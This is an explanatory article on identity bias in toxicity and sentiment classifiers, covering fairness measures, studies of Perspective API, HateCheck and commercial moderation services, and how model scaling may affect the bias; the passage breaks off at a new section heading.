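# Identity bias in toxicity and sentiment classifiers, and whether larger models reduce it

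## How toxicity and sentiment classifiers are built and tested for bias

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely people are to find a text rude or abusive. A sentiment classifier scores the feeling in a text, from negative to positive. Both often give two nearly identical texts different scores because they mention different social groups or because one is in a dialect. Researchers have measured this identity bias since about 2018. Since then, the language models behind such classifiers have grown from a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than a hundred billion, and researchers disagree about whether this growth has reduced the bias, worsened it or barely changed it.

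### From a text to a decision

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. It also lists scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Much of the research on bias relies on Perspective's scores, but the service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

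Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. "You make me sick", with no reference to any group, is toxic but not hate speech. The documentation for OpenAI's *Moderation* service makes a similar distinction. It classifies hateful remarks about chess players as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group.

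To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how this works in Talk, a commenting system for news sites with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher than that, Talk warns the writer and offers a chance to change it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it for a human moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. Another site could set the threshold at 0.5 and get different errors from the same scores.

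A Perspective score of 0.8 cannot safely be read as "80% toxic" or as a four-in-five chance that the comment is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are or how far human raters agree about it. Jigsaw normalises the scores on a set of texts that is half toxic and half harmless, a mix found in few real comment sections. Researchers then turn the scores into labels using thresholds that they often choose ad hoc and leave out of their papers. OpenAI advises developers to treat its own scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

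Toxicity scores are also used outside comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 50 of them, social scientists used it to measure the tone of online debate. In 29, developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and in 61, researchers used it to grade or probe the models' output.

Sentiment classifiers use different scales. Some return one of five whole numbers, like the stars on a review. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) analysed competition systems that returned a number from 0 to 1 for how positive a tweeter's state of mind was, or how angry, fearful, joyful or sad. Often people use the scores only to rank texts, without applying a threshold, and a small difference can still matter. The paper gives the example of a customer support system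 that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

*When computers learn to swear*, Google's launch announcement for Perspective, describes how human reviewers labelled hundreds of thousands of comments, and how the program then scored new comments by their similarity to the ones people had called toxic. Later classifiers of this kind usually start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text. Developers then train the model further on labelled examples of one task to produce a fine-tuned classifier.

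According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from differences between texts that people labelled safe and unsafe, since it is never given a definition of toxicity. It can also learn unrelated differences between the two sets. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive comments, the classifier can treat the name itself as evidence of toxicity.

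A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, for labelling a text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is built for this use: it takes a written policy and a text, and returns a judgement with its reasoning. A moderator can rewrite the policy and apply it the same day, whereas changing a fine-tuned classifier's policy would require collecting new labels and retraining. The prompted approach is slower and needs more computing power to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to review.

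The two types overlap, because gpt-oss-safeguard is a prompted classifier but is itself a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. It counts as prompted because it receives the policy with each request instead of learning it from the training data. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, it returns a reasoned decision, whereas most classifiers return a confidence score. Someone testing for bias can count errors from a plain "toxic" or "not toxic" label, but several of the measures below need a score.

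### Bias as an identity gap

"Bias" has many meanings in this literature, but here it means an identity gap, the difference in error rate or score between texts about one group and comparable texts about other groups or about none. This definition depends on what a text is about, not who wrote it. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) sort comments by whether they mention religion, race or gender, and note that they have no information on who wrote them. Their religion group would therefore include an atheist's comment about Islam but not a Muslim's comment about football.

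The simplest case is a false positive, in which the classifier flags a harmless mention of identity, such as someone writing that they live with two Muslims or that they are deaf. Baldini and colleagues describe the harm as a kind of censorship, which is worst where it quiets minority groups in public conversation.

Toxicity classifiers can also be biased against a dialect, even when the text names no group. A friendly greeting in African American English can get a higher toxicity score than the same greeting in another variety of English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) treats this separately from the bias that single words cause, because a word list can find tweets that contain "gay" or "female" but no list defines a dialect. The paper instead uses a statistical model that gives each tweet a probability for African American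 English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English and other varieties. The dialect model sorts some texts wrongly, so tests that depend on it give rougher results than tests on identity terms.

A classifier can also be biased in its false negatives, the hateful texts it fails to flag, if it misses attacks on one group more often than attacks on another. HateCheck tests for this with templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the target. Röttger and colleagues filled each slot with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a classifier catches "I hate [group]" for six of them but misses it for the seventh, the rest of the sentence cannot explain the difference. Baldini and colleagues note that a missed attack can leave people feeling threatened or disrespected.

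Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. A classifier that raises the score whenever a group's name appears will flag more harmless mentions of that group, but it will also miss fewer attacks on it. Removing the extra points corrects the false positives but may create false negatives. This is why HateCheck pairs harmless sentences with hateful ones that differ as little as possible, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

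The obvious weakness of templates is that hardly anyone writes that way. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a survey of test sets by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), templates give precise control over what changes between two sentences but little variety of language. Natural text is more varied, but it also reflects its writers' prejudices, so a tester may struggle to tell whether a gap comes from the model or from the texts. Testers must also find the relevant texts. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) asked human raters which identities each of 450,000 online comments referred to, because a search for identity terms would miss phrases like "people who do not believe in any god".

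### Error rates for each group

Most tests begin by counting errors. A false positive (FP) is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless text that it leaves alone. A false negative (FN) is a toxic text that it misses, and a true positive (TP) is a toxic text that it catches. "Positive" means toxic in this vocabulary and has nothing to do with positive sentiment. For the texts about a group g, the two error rates are

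FPR(g) = FP(g) / (FP(g) + TN(g))

FNR(g) = FN(g) / (FN(g) + TP(g))

The false positive rate uses only harmless texts, and the false negative rate uses only toxic texts. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 minus the false negative rate.

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 harmless comments that name a certain group and 1,000 that name no group. The classifier flags 120 of the first set and 30 of the second. The tester also has 200 toxic comments that name the group and 200 that name no group.

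| Invented example | Comments naming the group | Comments naming no group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 120 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 3% |
| Toxic comments | 200 | 200 |
| Toxic comments missed | 30 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 15% | 20% |

The identity gap in false positives is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points, or a ratio of four to one. The classifier also misses a smaller share of toxic comments that name the group than of those that don't. Both gaps are consistent with a classifier that scores comments too high when they name the group.

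To get a single figure out of such a table, many researchers use equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the idea as a condition that a fair classifier should meet. Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision (1 for toxic), Y for the true label and A for whether the text belongs to the group. The condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

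With y = 1 this demands equal true positive rates, and with y = 0 equal false positive rates. It does not demand that the classifier flag the same share of texts in both sets. That would be a bad demand for toxicity, since people really do attack some groups more than others, and a classifier that is always right would fail it. Baldini and colleagues turn the condition into a measure, the equalized odds difference (EOD), by taking the larger of the two gaps:

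EOD = max( |TPR(group) − TPR(rest)| , |FPR(group) − FPR(rest)| )

In the invented example, the true positive rates are 85% and 80%, a gap of 5 points, and the false positive rates differ by 9 points, so the EOD is 0.09. An EOD of zero would mean equal treatment on this measure. Readers cannot tell from the EOD alone which type of error produced it or which group fared worse, so a careful paper also gives the separate rates.

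What to compare a group with is a further choice. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, went through 146 papers and showed that 22 measures from the literature are variants of three designs. One compares groups in pairs. Another compares each group with a background, which may be all the test texts, the rest of them or a privileged group. The remaining design takes the scores of all groups at once and measures their spread. An early measure of the background type, the false positive equality difference (FPED), adds up the gaps over all groups:

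FPED = Σ over groups g of |FPR(all texts) − FPR(g)|

It is a sum rather than an average, so it tends to grow as a tester adds groups to the list. Values that two papers report for different lists of groups do not measure the same quantity.

### Measures that need no threshold

Every rate above depends on the threshold, so a classifier may look fair at 0.8 and unfair at 0.5 with the same scores. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed five measures computed directly from the scores, and many later papers use them.

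Three of these build on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, so some threshold separates them perfectly. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance.

A single AUC for the whole test set can hide a problem with one group, so Borkan and colleagues split the texts into those about the group (the "subgroup") and all the others (the "background"). They then compute the AUC on different mixtures of the two, including BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive").

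| Measure | Toxic texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless within the group, so expect errors of either kind |
| BPSN AUC | the background | the group | Harmless texts about the group outscore toxic texts about other things, so expect false positives |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the background | Toxic texts about the group score below harmless texts about other things, so expect false negatives |

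If a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every text about a group, the Subgroup AUC does not change, because the order within the group stays the same. The mixed versions are needed to detect such a shift. The BPSN AUC, for example, falls when some harmless texts about the group start to score higher than toxic background texts. The measures also stay stable when the share of toxic comments differs widely between groups, as it does in real data.

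Even when all three AUCs are perfect, a site can choose a threshold that is unfair to the group. Suppose harmless comments about the group score as high as 0.55, other harmless comments never score above 0.4, and every toxic comment scores above 0.6. Every toxic comment then scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs equal 1.0. A site with its threshold at 0.6 makes no errors, but a site with its threshold at 0.5 flags some harmless comments about the group and no other harmless comments.

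The Average Equality Gap (AEG) is more sensitive to shifts of this kind. It compares like with like, toxic texts with toxic texts and harmless with harmless:

Positive AEG = 1/2 − P(a random toxic background text outscores a random toxic text about the group)

Negative AEG = 1/2 − P(a random harmless background text outscores a random harmless text about the group)

Both AEGs run from −0.5 to 0.5, and the best value is 0, where either text is equally likely to score higher. A value above zero means that the classifier shifts the group's scores upward, so a low AEG doesn't mean what a low AUC means. A Positive AEG well below zero suggests that the classifier misses attacks on the group, and a Negative AEG well above zero suggests that it wrongly flags harmless texts. In the example with the fair threshold at 0.6, the Negative AEG could be large although every AUC is perfect. Borkan and colleagues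 treat differences in the AUCs as a likely problem and differences in the AEGs as only a possible one. They also show that a classifier can scatter a group's scores more widely around the same middle without changing any of the five measures much.

### Changing only the identity term

Comments about religion may be longer, angrier or harder to judge than comments about football, and any of these differences can produce a gap in error rates. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only the identity term, name or dialect and comparing the two outputs. This is the standard approach for sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, for instance, compare the scores for "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". First names do not come in natural pairs, so they compare the average score over one set of names with the average over another.

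*Bias Beyond English*, a study of sentiment classifiers in four languages, gives the usual formula for the overall result. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) defines the mean score difference over N sentence pairs as

(1/N) × Σ [ R(s | A = a) − R(s | A = b) ]

where R is the sentiment score of sentence s, a is the privileged version (male, or the racial majority) and b is the minoritised version. With scores from 1 to 5 the result lies between −4 and 4. Above zero, the classifier rates sentences about the minoritised group as more negative.

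An average like this can conceal a good deal. If 40 pairs out of 100 differ by one point, the mean is 0.4, and if 10 pairs differ by the full four points it is 0.4 again, although the second classifier turns some glowing sentences into damning ones. Differences in opposite directions can even cancel out to zero. *Bias Beyond English* deals with the first problem by also tabulating each pair's two scores against each other. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid the cancelling in their measure for toxicity, the counterfactual token fairness gap, by ignoring the sign. For a text x, with f for the classifier's score, it is

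gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all versions x′ with a different identity term

and the gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain such a term. The cost is that the measure no longer shows which group the classifier disfavours.

Counterfactual tests assume that both versions of a sentence deserve the same score, but sometimes they do not. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Likewise, a sentence built on a stereotype about one group may attack that group but make no sense about any other. If a developer forced the scores to be equal, the more vulnerable group could lose protection. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrate on harmless comments, where they expect such pairs to be rarer. Swapping a single word is also not always enough. The natural counterpart of "Christians go to church"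 is "Jews go to temple", which changes two words, and to test dialect, a tester has to rewrite the whole sentence without changing its meaning.

A classifier can pass a counterfactual test and fail on equalized odds, or the reverse. Suppose one identity term occurs only in news reports and another only in personal posts. A classifier that labels all of these texts correctly satisfies equalized odds, even if swapping the terms would make it mislabel them. Another classifier might ignore the terms, and so pass every swap, but fail on equalized odds because it classifies the news reports well and the personal posts badly. Equalized odds measures errors on texts people actually write, while the counterfactual test comes closer to showing whether the identity term caused those errors.

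### What "scaling" can mean

In claims that larger models are more or less biased, "larger" most plainly means having more parameters, but it can mean having more pretraining data, the text a model learns language from before it is trained for a task. People also use "scaling" loosely for the overall progress from older to newer models, much of which comes from post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

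Model size, the amount of training text and post-training are easy to confuse because they usually change together. A company's new flagship model tends to have more parameters than the old one, more training text and a new round of post-training. If the new model has a smaller identity gap, any of the three could be the cause. Academic comparisons have a milder form of the problem. Baldini and colleagues tested models from 12 million to 400 million parameters, chosen to cover different architectures and styles of training as well as different sizes. A difference between two of those models may therefore be due to something other than size. The researchers also treat the amount of fine-tuning data, the labelled examples for the task, as a separate quantity, which belongs to the classifier and not to the pretrained model.

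A cleaner comparison changes only one factor. OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard models by further training its gpt-oss models, and both come in the same two sizes, about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A tester can measure the effect of the extra training by comparing a gpt-oss model with the safeguard model of the same size. Comparing the smaller safeguard model with the larger one comes closer to showing the effect of size.

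Bias can be upstream, in the pretrained model itself (for example, in the words it predicts after a group's name), or downstream, in the finished classifier's decisions. All the measures above concern downstream bias. More parameters could in principle increase upstream bias while reducing downstream bias, because fine-tuning or a written policy can change how the pretrained model's bias affects the classifier's decisions. If a commercial developer publishes neither a model's parameter count nor its training data, an outside tester can measure the downstream gap precisely but cannot tell which kind of scaling changed it.

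## What was found in toxicity classifiers: harmless mentions of a group scored as toxic

Jigsaw's early toxicity classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and three colleagues at Jigsaw traced the error to the comments used to train the classifiers. They also wrote template sentences to measure the error, and auditors were still using those templates in 2024.

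### How a group's name becomes a signal

The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or harmless. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in the toxic comments and in all comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it |
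|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

These shares make "gay" a strong sign that a comment is toxic. In the paper's test set, which comes from the same source, 9.6% of comments are toxic. If the training set has a similar rate, 100,000 comments include 9,600 toxic ones, and 3% of those, or 288, contain "gay". About 500 of the 100,000 contain the word, so roughly 58% of comments with "gay" are toxic. The same calculation for "atheist" gives about 9%, no higher than the rate for all comments.

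Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Raising the score whenever "gay" appears reduces errors because most of the training comments containing the word are toxic. To learn when the word is harmless, the classifier needs many harmless comments that contain it, but only about 200 in every 100,000 training comments were of this kind. Dixon and colleagues note that their networks could take context into account but had too few examples to learn it from. The shortness of a sentence like "I am a gay man" adds to the problem, because toxic comments also tend to be short.

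The classifier would have learned the shortcut from the mix of comments even if the raters had judged every comment correctly.

Who this bias harms depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site removes everything above a threshold, people who write about being gay have their comments removed. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and everyone else waits longer.

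### Adding harmless examples

To reduce the bias, the researchers changed the training data without changing the network. They added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, enough to bring the proportion of toxic examples for each term into line with the average for comments of similar length. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be free of abuse. They checked 1,000 of the passages and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia article passages added instead. They trained each version ten times because results vary from run to run.

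The test set contained 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]". Adding the targeted passages reduced the false positive equality difference (the sum of the terms' gaps in false positive rate) by 29%, while adding the random passages raised it by 5%. The targeted passages also reduced the gaps in false negative rate by 16%, so the improvement did not come from missing more attacks on particular groups. The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. The targeted passages increased the training data by less than 4%, and the model stayed the same size.

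The method works only for terms that someone has thought to put on the list, and most of the gap remained.

### Two versions of Perspective

Jigsaw then used the remedy in Perspective itself. Borkan and colleagues used 77,000 template sentences covering 50 identity terms to compare the service's first toxicity classifier with the sixth version, which was trained with the extra harmless examples.

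| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative AEG, first version | Negative AEG, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that it gave a harmless sentence containing the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. The sixth version did this 9% of the time.

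The Negative AEG changed little. After the update it was 0.47 for "gay", which means that a harmless sentence with that word outscored other harmless sentences in 97% of comparisons. The update moved these sentences below most of the toxic ones, but a site with a low threshold would still flag them before other harmless sentences. Among sentences that contained "gay", the first version already separated insults from self-descriptions, with a Subgroup AUC of 0.98, but it scored both too high.

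Word counts do not easily explain the scores for "bisexual". The word was rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments (0.01%) than in Wikipedia comments overall (0.03%), yet both versions of Perspective gave harmless sentences containing it much higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences. Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on a different mix of comments, or the classifier may have applied what it had learned about related words such as "gay". The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

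Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments and found more bias than in the templates. The sixth version did better on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the new examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The sixth version was no better on comments mentioning black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples.

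The association has some basis in the real comments, where raters judged 28% of those about gay or lesbian people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier that learns this pattern has learned something true of the collection as a whole, but it doesn't help judge whether a particular comment is abusive.

### Harmless sentences that resemble hate

HateCheck tested classifiers on more than single words. To find out what moderation systems get wrong, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several complained that people who quote abuse to condemn it get flagged. The researchers used the interviews and earlier research to design 29 tests, 18 of hateful and 11 of harmless content, with a total of 3,728 short texts. Five annotators judged each text, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.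 Disagreement over what counts as hate therefore explains few of the classifiers' errors.

In December 2020 and January 2021 they tested four classifiers. Two were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from Google. One had learned from about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other from about 100,000. The third was Perspective, with its score for attacks on identity and a threshold of 0.5. The last, a commercial service called SiftNinja, wrongly flagged none of the neutral or positive mentions, but only because it flagged so little: it caught just 9% of the hateful texts. The others flagged harmless texts at these rates:

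| Harmless text | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention ("We are a group of [identity]") | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive mention ("[identity] are great") | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% |

Perspective flagged far fewer neutral mentions than either BERT model, perhaps because of the examples Jigsaw had added. But it flagged almost half of the compliments and nearly all of the negated hateful statements. It seems to have treated a group's name combined with emotional or violent words as a sign of toxicity, and adding encyclopedia passages would do little to correct that.

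The results by group show the opposite error, which is missing hateful sentences. Each group had the same 421 sentences, with only the identity term changed. The BERT model with the smaller training set classified 69% to 74% of them correctly for six groups, but only 35% for women. These figures are not miss rates, because they include harmless sentences. But at most 108 of the 421 sentences about women can be harmless under HateCheck's design. Even if the model got all of those wrong, it must have missed more than half of the hateful ones, compared with about a quarter of all the hateful texts in HateCheck.

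The other BERT model did better on sentences about women, at 52%, but classified only 37% of those about disabled people correctly, compared with 71% for the first model. The two models had the same architecture and size, which suggests that the difference came from their training tweets. Perspective scored about 80% for all seven groups. It made severe errors on negated hate and quoted abuse, but at about the same rate for every group. A classifier can have almost no gap between groups and still be bad at recognising harmless talk about any of them.

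Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one weakness, and that HateCheck covers only English and seven groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages but left out the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

### Disability and place

Disability was missing from much of the early work. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, collected these scores from Perspective:

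| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the last one.

Such short sentences are close to the worst case, because they contain little besides the identity term. Hutchinson and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with 56 phrases for disabled people. On average, phrases that advocacy and professional bodies recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by only 0.007, while phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Some types of disability produced larger shifts even with the recommended wording, but the average effect in ordinary sentences was far smaller than in the table.

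The researchers then looked for a cause in a public set of comments from Jigsaw. Raters had labelled 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. This is the same kind of imbalance as for "gay". The researchers also compared comments with and without a mention of mental illness, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were unusually common in the comments that mentioned it. So even when toxicity is balanced, the training data often pairs mental illness with grim subjects.

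Toxic-BERT, another toxicity classifier, had the same problem as Perspective. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) found statistically significant bias against disabled people in two versions of it.

All these tests begin with a list of groups the researchers already had in mind. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) instead drew their terms from 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic in each country. They then replaced "person" with each noun in 33 template sentences and recorded how the score changed.

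Strong insults gave every sentence a high score, as they should. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores most in sentences that were already in the middle of the range, where a small increase can move a text over a threshold. Words for where someone is from also affected scores. "You are a Tamilian!", about someone from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

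To check which words were harmless, Ghosh and colleagues asked people in each country to rate them. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" no more offensive than words that left Perspective's scores unchanged. Nigerian raters did find their own country's list more offensive, but it mixed "feminist" and "africans" with mild insults. A word's automatic grouping therefore only suggests bias until local people have judged the word.

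### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024, when companies had already known of the problem for years. The services may have changed since then.

The audit used four collections of labelled texts. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains veiled hate and stereotypes written by people, and ToxiGen contains similar material that is largely machine-generated. In each cell below, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

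| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% or 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's last entry is uncertain. The audit gives a false negative rate of 33%, but OpenAI's 70% accuracy on a collection that is half hateful implies a rate of about 54%.

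Part of this variation comes from thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's AUC on Civil Comments was only 0.67, so no threshold could have made it accurate. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments is somewhat suspect because Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published that dataset.

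For individual groups, the audit mainly reports an older measure, the pinned AUC, which is the AUC on a mix of a group's texts and an equal number drawn from the whole collection. On Civil Comments, Perspective reached 0.98 for texts about Latino people, 0.95 for disability, 0.87 for black people and 0.86 for LGBTQIA+ people. Amazon's lowest figures were also for black and LGBTQIA+ people. Google scored 0.45 for disability, which is worse than chance. A low pinned AUC does not show which type of error a classifier makes, but the audit also includes a direct count. Out of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. The auditors put its false positive rate at up to 99% in such cases.

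The auditors also ran a counterfactual test with 34 pairs of terms. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". The largest gap the auditors highlighted was for "gay", which raised scores by 0.24 compared with its counterpart. "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05, so the choice of word matters as well as the group. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall. The test had too few sentences about disability to support a conclusion.

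Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but in the counterfactual test, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to its scores. The auditors suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam" or paraphrases, may have raised the scores.

To see which words mattered, the auditors applied SHAP to the texts each service had misclassified. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a text and measures how the score changes when a given word is restored. The average change is that word's contribution. Among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen were "gay", "muslim", "chinese" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. The auditors examined only errors, so they could not determine how often the same words led to correct decisions, but the results fit the shortcut that Dixon and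 colleagues described.

Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of 928 false positives by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Other causes included reclaimed slurs, condemnations of hate and dialect, which accounted for up to 7% of cases. The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

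### A puzzling result from 2026

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated HateBench, an earlier study that tested classifiers on texts language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags were mistakes. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the other classifiers had the same problem with this group.

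The individual examples are real errors of a familiar kind, but the ratio of 508 to 87 should not be taken as Perspective's normal error rate. The problem does not appear when Becker and colleagues analyse the original study's results. They attribute it to their thresholds, which they chose to give the best overall performance. If they are right, this is a clear example of a threshold that suits the whole collection but fails one group. However, their threshold for Perspective was fairly close to the original one, so it is doubtful that it could explain so large a change. It is also unclear how Perspective could have flagged 595 texts, since the original collection has about 230 texts per group on average and the new one has 314 about gay people.

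### Missed hate without slurs

A classifier that reacts too strongly to identity terms often catches blunt attacks on those groups, but it can miss more of the attacks that are only implied. In HateCheck, Perspective caught 99% of sentences that expressed open hatred of a named group and 85% of those that named the group but only implied contempt, for instance by refusing to date its members.

Classifiers miss more hateful texts when the familiar words are absent. Many ToxiGen texts use neither a slur nor a group's usual name, and four of the five services in the 2025 audit probably missed more than half of the hateful ones. In the attribution test, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped to push hateful texts below the threshold. The auditors sorted a sample of each service's misses by hand and attributed 19% to 28% to veiled hate and another 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar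 way of referring to the group. They disagreed with the label in 7% to 12% of cases, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

Slurs from outside the regions the classifier usually handles also receive low toxicity scores. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, a sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18. The score rose to 0.71 when they replaced the word with "prostitutes in the press".

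Raising the toxicity threshold reduces the number of harmless texts flagged but lets more toxic ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. In the audit, the services made both errors with LGBTQIA+ people, flagging harmless texts about them and missing coded attacks on them.

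## What was found in sentiment classifiers, small and large

Sentiment classifiers also change their scores when only a name or a gendered word changes. Most systems researchers have tested show this shift, which is typically a few hundredths of the scale or less and tends to follow familiar stereotypes.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

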